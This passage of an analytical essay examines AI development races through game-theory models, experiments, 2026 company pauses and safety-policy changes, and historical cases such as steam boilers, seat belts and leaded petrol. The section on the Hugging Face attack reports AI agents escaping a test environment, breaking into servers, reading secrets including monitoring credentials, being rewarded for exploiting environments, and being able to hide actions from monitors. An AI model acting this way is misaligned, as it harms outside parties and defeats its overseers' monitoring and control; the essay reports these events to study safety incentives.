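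Here, a company that expects its rival to slow down does better by slowing down too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The difficulty is that each company has to be confident the other will slow down, which fits what Hassabis and Amodei said.

Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. In Gan's model, developers keep racing at a 75% risk mainly because every developer's AI is dangerous, so a leader that slows down removes only its own share of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced AI is dangerous, so a leader that slows to the pace of safety removes all the danger until its rival catches up. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether an AI slightly behind the frontier could also cause a catastrophe.

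Fear also has to come early enough to make the leading developer pause. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader may race forever, even when the risk is high. It would lose too much growth by pausing, and it would still be exposed to the danger until safety caught up.

#### Seeing and trusting the rival

Developers use some models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not know how advanced those models are. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay before release makes cheating on a slowdown more attractive, because the cheater can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of risk, companies can keep pace with safety only if this delay is short enough. For example, if a developer always released a model within a month of training it, its rivals would soon know whether it had broken a promise to slow down.

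Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge made the race in their model more dangerous, but the teams in it choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other afterwards. A team can use what it knows only to decide how much safety to give up. Companies that can keep watching each other have a reason to hold back, because each knows that if it speeds up, its rival will notice and may speed up too.

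In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can never restart, so trust matters even more. If each company suspects strongly enough that its rival is the kind that never stops, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Detecting a rival's stop faster can at first make an early stop harder to achieve, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Waiting becomes unattractive only when detection is fast enough.

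### How people behave in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

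The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, or the two shared it if they were tied. However, a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose all their points. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds where they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, someone in the 90% group who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds and won would have a 30% chance of losing everything.

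Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, but their results supported neither. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's scores on a separate test of risk attitudes to predict their choices, but the scores didn't.

Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the most detailed analysis. This was often a sensible response. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Unsafe, a player who always chooses Safe earns 5.4 points, while one who always chooses Unsafe ties and earns 6.8 points on average, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

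The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, people who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. But this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis didn't account for each person's first choice. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly in the opposite direction. Since the researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

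In the experiment, an Unsafe player risked only their own points, whereas an unsafe AI developer may also endanger its rivals and the public. The results suggest that people match a reckless rival, but they don't show how people would behave if their recklessness could hurt others.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among the models, the share ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People also varied much more from one another than repeated runs of most models did. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

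These figures are poor evidence of how an AI system would run a company. When Pham and colleagues tested a small open-weight model outside the group of seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its choices could also change when the researchers described the same game with different labels, so a model that chooses Safe may be responding to the word rather than to the risk.

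### Could better safety methods make the race more dangerous?

Developers may use a safer method to speed up, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Gan tests this by making safety research more productive for all three developers. The second column of the table shows the risk if they kept their original speed, and the last column shows the risk after they adjust it.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the original speed | Capability research share after adjusting | Risk after adjusting |
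|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Racing faster cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement, so most of the benefit remains. The more productive safety research becomes, the lower the risk, even after developers respond by racing as fast as they can.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress can discourage racing. Companies that keep pace with safety can then grow more quickly, so they give up less by not racing. But even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can, they may still race if each expects the other to.

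Some people in the AI safety movement argue that technical safety research increases the total risk unless the law makes every developer use the results. On this view, careful developers slow down to adopt new safeguards, while careless ones ignore them and pull ahead. Their better models attract more investment and help them build the next ones, so their lead grows. Gan's calculation doesn't address this objection, because it applies the benefits of safety research equally to every developer.

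Whether this happens depends on how much a safeguard slows down the developer that adopts it. Suppose two developers are equally likely to finish first. The careful one's AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless one's a 30% chance, so the overall risk is 20%. A safeguard then cuts the careful developer's risk to 5%. If the delay reduces its chance of finishing first from 50% to 30%, the overall risk rises to 22.5%. If its chance falls only to 45%, the overall risk drops to 18.75%. The safeguard reduces the overall risk as long as the careful developer still has more than a 40% chance of finishing first.

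The weakest step in the objection is therefore the assumption that safety work slows a developer down a lot. Anthropic's later filters add about 1% to the computing needed to run its models, which is unlikely to decide a race, although a safeguard that adds months of testing before every release might. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by working on methods that take so little time and computing that even a careless developer would adopt them, or that make a model more reliable for its customers. Work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests another reply, which is that rivals may slow down when a careful developer convincingly commits to slowing down.

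Abandoning safety research would also leave lawmakers with fewer effective safeguards to require. But Gan's results support the objection's focus on rules that bind every developer. If all three developers had to spend 25% of their computing on safety research instead of 5% but still raced, they would put the rest into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4.1%.

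## What have AI companies done when safety conflicted with their commercial interests?

AI companies have several times had to choose whether to slow down alone, which would mean giving up some commercial gains while removing only part of the danger. They have loosened promises that would have required them to stop while rivals continued. They have also paused some work at real expense, usually for a few weeks and after something had gone wrong.

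### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Other developers followed with similar policies, all of them voluntary. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared such commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and then improves. Rigorous research could take decades, so he thought critics should focus less on gaps in the first draft than on whether the company keeps revising it and resolves its open questions.

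This is a reasonable defence of changing a rule that turns out to be pointless. But a company can also change a rule because keeping it would be expensive, and outsiders may struggle to tell which reason applied. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 the company applied third-level protections to Claude Opus 4 at its release, because tests suggested the model might help novices make biological weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic had described in general terms which abilities would call for the fourth level, but had not produced the detailed tests for warning signs that it originally promised.

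An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision, which had dropped the rule seven months before the release that would have broken it. However, Anthropic's main list of revisions did not mention the change, which appeared only in a marked-up copy of the policy.

Two other revisions tied safety commitments to what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only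 if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Both changes rest on the argument that one company's restraint achieves little if a less careful company takes its place. Gan's calculation partly supports this, but in that calculation a developer that slows down alone still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, which is a lot to give up.

A clause like OpenAI's also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60 and still be more protective than the rival. The clause's other conditions might prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

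Exit clauses also give rivals less reason to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits to going slowly. The commitment is much less convincing if the company has announced the conditions under which it will speed up again. But that company has at least told the public what it will probably do, while a company that made a stricter promise might break it under pressure.

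### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In late May, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), an internal team noticed that models under evaluation were reaching the open internet from a closed test environment. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

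At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers behind its live services and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They did much of this within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

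The decision in June looks more like a misjudged alarm than a deliberate choice of profit over safety. But commercial pressure can affect how much evidence staff need before they stop work. Stopping an evaluation delays research immediately, while an attack on a stranger may seem unlikely. If staff must be sure of the danger before they stop, they will let most of the uncertain cases continue.

After the attack, OpenAI reversed this presumption. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes rules under which the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Such a rule might well have stopped the June evaluation, and writing it did not require a research breakthrough.

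OpenAI also began monitoring much more of its internal work. Before the attack, it had focused on the work it thought riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. Anthropic reported that the filters that check its customers' conversations add about 1%. The two systems do different jobs, but safeguards against a developer's own agents can evidently require far more computing than safeguards on customers' conversations.

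### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta held back

In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. Several other delays followed at OpenAI and elsewhere.

| Company | What it held back | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous at hacking | Resumed after two weeks |
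| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | The same | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Improving alignment and security | Paused for several weeks |
| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Delayed |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access in September | Resumed on 1 October |
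| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | October release shelved |

Both of OpenAI's training pauses have ended. The second lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems so that staff could fix the weaknesses the agents found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one weakness was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so the pause also helped outsiders.

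OpenAI resumed training with better security, but without the level of evidence it hopes developers will eventually provide. On 28 September, three days before the restart, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a thorough argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said that AI's unpredictability makes it hard to reach.

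On 22 October two outside safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By 22 October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

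#### What the delays cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a sum. Many projects involving Astra were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. On 18 November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledged that its new requirements slow its releases.

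There is little sign that rivals gained from the August pause, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. Anthropic was well placed to take OpenAI's customers, but its growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others, partly because Astra was impressive and people disliked several recent Claude models.

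Those sales figures can't show the whole cost, because a pause in training also delays models due months later. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, a little less than the month that lowers a racing developer's expected payoff by 2.75% in Gan's calculation. OpenAI also stopped only part of its work in August. A company halting all its work for a year would be a much better test of whether restraint lets rivals take over, but none has done this.

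The pauses also don't prove that OpenAI put safety ahead of profit. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits, lost customers or government restrictions like the export controls that Anthropic faced in June. If OpenAI's managers thought that 25 days of lost training would cost less than a second attack, they would have paused even if they cared only about money, as the optimistic view of AI safety predicts.

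GPT-6.1 Astra fits that explanation too, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its authority. However, the company might have earned a lot from the model before anything went wrong, so the decision is better evidence of caution than a pause after an attack.

### The calls to "pace the frontier"

After the attack, employees of AI companies and leading safety experts signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called on countries to coordinate the speed of AI development. OpenAI used the letter's language when it announced its August pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries", according to Fortune.

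On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it moves, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and mentioned the delay of Meta's own model.

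Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay appeared (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). The release did not break any promise in the essay, because Amodei had not offered to slow down alone. Anthropic did commit to evaluators, but they cost a company far less than a missed release. Altman and Musk also risked little by agreeing, because each endorsed a slowdown that would bind his rivals as well. A developer in a race should want that even if it has no intention of slowing down by itself.

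Zuckerberg's example only partly supports his view. Meta could delay one model without any agreement, just as OpenAI could pause for 11 days, but a company that expects to fall behind permanently if it paused has a much stronger reason to carry on.

Companies also moved quickly to protect their commercial interests after the attack. Perrigo reports that, within days of the news, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic didn't. Amodei said he would not support a ban, but called for the government to test every model above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed. Anthropic competes with free open-weight models, so such a rule could help its business as well as the public.

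### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe what could go wrong, and investors may sue if it leaves out something important. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that those 93 pages make up nearly a third of the document and include a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies often list every risk they can think of, so the length alone is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic's managers are. Still, risks took up about 80 of 261 pages in an earlier version that Wang and Soni reviewed, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, had used about 38 of 277.

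Anthropic told investors that it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI, but that the returns on its safety spending were uncertain. Yeni Şafak quotes its warning that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that do without them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also said the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures, which would leave dangers that its own precautions could not remove.

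The filing also shows why a delay would be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise that by 10%, each month of extra testing would cost Anthropic $560 million in sales, and more if customers switched to a rival and stayed there. Anthropic has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers even if its sales fall, which is about six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

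Anthropic did not tell investors how much it spends on safety. It had said earlier that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. In Gan's model, racing developers use 5% of all their computing power for safety research. Anthropic also uses computing power to serve customers, so safety's share of the total that week was below 6% and may have been no higher than the model's 5%. But one week may not be typical, and the figure excludes safety researchers' pay.

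Safety and competition conflict most sharply in Anthropic's plans to automate AI research. According to Mowshowitz, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI systems take over developing their successors. But CBS News reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that new models could then arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and make them safe. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

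None of these disclosures helps the people outside the company who would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Investors who dislike the risks can decline to buy the shares, but people harmed by an AI system have no such choice. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

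### Do companies hold back only after a failure?

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that AI companies stop for safety reasons only after an incident. OpenAI had warnings in May and June but did not stop until after its agents had attacked another company. Its September pause also followed an incident, although a less serious one that it contained itself. If this pattern holds, companies will act only after an accident bad enough to frighten their managers, which would not protect against a first accident that was catastrophic.

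But companies have sometimes taken precautions before anyone was hurt. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in 2025 because of its own test results. No epidemic had happened, and few customers would have noticed if the company had left the protections out. The protections did not keep Opus 4 off the market. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, but by then the public was alarmed and governments were watching, so managers' own concern may not have been the only reason. A few concerned people can probably get a company to add a safeguard like Anthropic's without help from the public, but there is no comparable example of a company giving up months of progress before any incident.

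Employees have some power because a developer that loses its researchers falls behind. OpenAI's staff, for example, protested before its president backed away from a second donation to Leading the Future. But the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for coordination between countries, which no employer can deliver alone. Employees who stay may also come to accept great danger. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Wang and Soni.

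Leaders can do more for safety if investors cannot remove them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against other people's interests and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the board, and a company controlled by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore could not vote out the managers for going too slowly.

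This protects a founder whether they want to hold back or race. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that its members look better suited to running a company well than to overseeing AI safety. He also thinks Anthropic is understating to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. If so, the company may be more careful than its prospectus suggests. But investors and users can't count on that, and the arrangement doesn't reduce the pressure from competitors or the cost of chips.

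Some critics think comparing AI companies with one another sets far too low a standard. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that nobody can build superhuman AI safely with current methods. On the book's website, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* describes even the more cautious companies as "still reckless". It accuses Anthropic of changing its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it cannot meet them, and of having vague plans for what comes next. It adds that Volkswagen and Boeing still dominate their industries despite scandals over cutting corners, so careless companies do not necessarily go out of business.

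Obsolete's account of Claude Opus 4 supports the complaint about changing commitments, though the timing in that case was less damning than "last minute" implies. The broader criticism is harder to answer. The critics cite Amodei's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI causes a catastrophe for civilisation. No regulator would let an airline fly with a risk close to that, even if its competitors were much worse. Anthropic usually replies that less careful companies would build the technology anyway. The critics respond that a company which believes this should be begging world leaders to stop the race. Amodei's September essay moved towards this by calling for global cooperation on the pace of AI, but it did not ask governments to halt development, and Anthropic has continued to release new models.

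## What made earlier dangerous products safer?

When AI companies have stopped work for safety reasons, they have usually done so only after an incident. Steamboat owners, carmakers and oil companies had many more accidents and warnings to learn from, and their products still took decades to become safe.

### Steam boilers

In the early nineteenth century, steamboats moved people and goods quickly between towns along the Mississippi and its tributaries. Their high-pressure engines were crude, but they suited a region with plenty of fuel and little money or skilled labour. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why most boiler explosions happened at or near docks. Crews kept up steam while they loaded, because reheating the boiler took time. But the pumps that supplied the boiler with water ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped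 when the boat did. The water level fell, the fire heated metal that water no longer covered, and the weakened boiler could burst.

Steamboat boiler explosions killed passengers and crew, while the owner lost a boat. Passengers couldn't judge the state of a boiler, but they kept travelling, and traffic on the western rivers grew more than fifteenfold between 1831 and 1860. Their choice may have been reasonable, since Langlois and colleagues think stagecoaches were considerably more dangerous.

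Starting in 1826, several states passed steamboat inspection laws. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws applied only to travel within each state and had almost no effect. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and the U.S. Congress responded with the first federal safety regulation. The law barred inspectors from having a stake in making engines or boilers, but gave them no standards to apply. Their only income was the $5 an owner paid for each inspection, so a hasty inspector could earn more than a careful one. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners couldn't have paid.

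In 1852 the U.S. Congress set up a federal inspection service for passenger boats. Its inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, and had to test every boiler each year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Each boat also needed a safety valve in a locked case that the crew could not tamper with. A boat that did not comply could not get its licence. Western boat owners wanted the inspection system changed, partly so that the government would pay for it. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may also have freed owners from the pressure to compete by hiring unqualified engineers, in which case it worked as a common rule.

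The table below shows boiler explosions on the western rivers, calculated from Langlois and colleagues' annual figures. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 21 | 246 | 92 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 92 | 111 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 | 72 |

Travel became much safer after 1838, but so many more people travelled that the number of deaths per year still rose.

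The 1838 law looks more effective in the table than it probably was. Boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s, and once Langlois and colleagues allowed for this trend, they found no effect from the first law. They found a large effect from the second law. They estimate that without it there would have been more than four times as many explosions per mile in 1853, but only 1.7 times as many in 1860, because boilers would have kept improving anyway.

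One improvement was the "doctor", a separate pump that kept water flowing to the boiler while a boat was docked. It spread shortly before 1852 and let crews keep up steam without the boiler running dry. Knowledge about boilers spread more slowly. The Franklin Institute ran government-funded experiments on them in the 1830s but printed only 500 separate copies of its report. A fuller account reached a wide readership in 1849, more than a decade later.

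The worst accident came in 1865, after both laws. The steamer *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi and killed over 1,800 people, according to HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. That was more than all the boiler explosions on the western rivers killed between 1839 and 1852.

#### Inspection by insurers

The steamboat laws did not make factories safer. HSB, an insurer founded in 1866, writes that a boiler exploded almost every four days in America during the 1850s. Factory owners assumed that a boiler would occasionally explode and kill a worker or two.

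In England, the Manchester Steam Users' Association inspected boilers but did not at first cover losses. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* credits another English company, founded in 1859, with first combining inspection and insurance, and HSB brought the combination to America. An inspector under the 1838 law collected $5 whether or not the boiler later exploded, but an insurer that passed a bad boiler had to pay for the damage, so it had good reason to inspect carefully.

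In January 1871, HSB's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*. Two years earlier, the company had reported that in one month, one of its 2,500 boilers was slightly damaged, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. These figures come from the insurer itself, and owners who bought inspections may already have been more careful, so the figures don't show how many explosions the inspections prevented.

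HSB also says its standards became the usual specifications for building and maintaining boilers. But insurance was voluntary, so owners who disliked inspections could go without it. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon wrote rules for building boilers. In 1914, 88 years after the first state inspection law, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers drew up a national code, which states and cities then made law.

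### Cars and seat belts

American carmakers in the 1950s competed on styling and horsepower, even though crashes were killing more than 38,000 people a year. Most of the dead were travelling in cars, so buyers and their families had much more reason to want safer cars than a factory owner had to want a safer boiler.

Even so, many of them distrusted seat belts. They expected a belt to trap them in a burning or sinking car, and believed they would be safer if a crash threw them clear. Researchers at Cornell University found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022), studies by the carmakers Ford and Nash found that many customers were removing the belts from their cars.

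Buyers also had trouble telling a good belt from a bad one. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, describes a 1956 test in which 26 of 39 brands failed minimum standards. The carmakers' trade association, which General Motors dominated, had helped block an earlier attempt to set a common standard.

#### Did safety sell?

For its 1956 models, Ford increased its advertising budget and spent a third of it promoting safety. Every car came with stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel, while seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost extra. But Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales that winter, and by late summer Ford had stopped mentioning safety in its advertisements. The industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* (1955), a museum's note on one of the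 advertisements.

Ronan disputes this. By Ford's count, one buyer in seven ordered belts (11% by another count), and 45% ordered the padding. Only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Suppliers used to making about 50 buckles a month had to make 1,000 a day. Ford's market share also rose slightly, from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956.

However, Ford's share rose again in 1957, to 30.4%, after the company had gone back to selling style and speed, so market share doesn't show whether the campaign won or lost customers. The belt orders are better evidence. They show that a sizeable minority of buyers would pay for belts, but about six in seven would not, even during the biggest safety campaign the industry had ever run.

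Ronan also repeats the lawyer Ralph Nader's accusation that General Motors executives pressed Ford to stop advertising safety, because reminding people about crashes might put them off cars altogether. If this is true, the executives thought one company's safety advertising could hurt its competitors' sales as well as its own.

#### Belts that nobody wore

Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee. Congress passed a federal car safety law in 1966, and new cars had to have seat belts from 1968.

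In the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a seat belt, roughly the proportion of Ford buyers who had ordered one in 1956. Regulators had required that 1974 models not start until the people in front buckled up, but this annoyed drivers so much that Congress banned the requirement within a year. Use rose only after states began to fine people for not wearing belts, starting with New York in 1984. By 1990 about half of Americans wore them, and today about nine in ten do.

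Ronan calculates that Ford's retreat caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths by delaying seat belts for ten years. The calculation uses Ford's estimate that belts in every car would save 20,000 lives a year, but belts save only people who wear them. If only one person in seven had worn them, the same estimate would give fewer than 30,000 deaths.

#### Did drivers cancel out the benefit?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that federal car safety standards had not reduced road deaths. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and may drive faster. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died without the standards, and found that about the same number had actually died, with fewer deaths among people in cars but more among pedestrians.

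Suppose seat belts halve a driver's chance of dying in a crash, and drivers respond by crashing twice as often. Just as many drivers die as before, but they hit twice as many pedestrians. If drivers really behaved like this, a safety feature that protects its owner would create a negative externality.

Later evidence does not support an offset this large. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared belt use and deaths across American states from 1983 to 1997. They found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had claimed, and saw no sign that it made drivers more careless. Unlike these drivers, Gan's racing developers offset some of the benefit of safer methods, but far from all of it.

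Peltzman was right that earlier trends matter. Langlois and colleagues report that road deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles fell from 18.2 in the mid-1920s to 6.0 in 1957, before any federal standards existed. The rate fell by only 8% over the next decade, then by 39% between 1967 and 1977. The standards probably contributed to this faster decline, although a lower national speed limit from 1974 also helped.

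#### Ratings that buyers could see

Safety became a selling point for cars once buyers could compare how safe they were. The US government began publishing crash-test results in 1979 and later turned them into star ratings. A European programme published its first results in 1997. The Rover 100, a small car with an old design, got one star out of four for protecting adults, and Rover stopped making it within about a year.

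Crash-test ratings gave carmakers a reason to do better than the law required. They came more than 20 years after Ford's safety campaign, and someone other than the carmakers had to run the tests.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which allowed more powerful designs. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that a penny's worth treated a gallon of petrol and that motorists liked the extra power. Thomas Midgley, who led the work, estimated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

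Leaded petrol first harmed the workers who made it. Lead vapour drove many of them violently insane, and in the first few years it killed 11 according to the United Nations Environment Programme, or as many as 19 according to Kovarik. Car exhaust then spread lead to everyone, and it harmed young children most. A motorist got the whole benefit of the extra power but breathed in only a tiny part of the lead from the car's exhaust, and few could have noticed the effect anyway. Within a few years, nearly all American petrol contained lead.

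Scientists had warned General Motors before it began selling leaded petrol in 1923. When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger, Midgley replied that his team had thought seriously about it but had no experimental data. After the workers' deaths, New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. In April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* reproduces his speech.

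#### The alternatives and the science

The companies behind the additive publicly claimed that nothing else would work, although they had privately discussed several substitutes. Petrol containing 10% to 20% alcohol resisted knocking just as well. Ford, a rival of General Motors, reported that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make, so the alcohol in a gallon of blended fuel would have cost 1 to 4 cents and replaced some of the petrol. Lead was cheaper, but probably not by much. Kovarik argues that General Motors chose lead because it expected to make more money from it.

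In 1926 a committee of medical experts found "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded gasoline. The committee had examined garage workers for only a few months, so it warned that longer exposure might be harmful and asked for the research to continue. Independent research then largely stopped for 40 years. Most research on the effects of lead came from a laboratory run by Robert Kehoe, who was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive. Kehoe maintained that lead in the body was natural, and harmless below a certain level.

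In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that air in the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He lost research funding and nearly lost his job, but later studies of polar ice supported his findings.

#### How it ended

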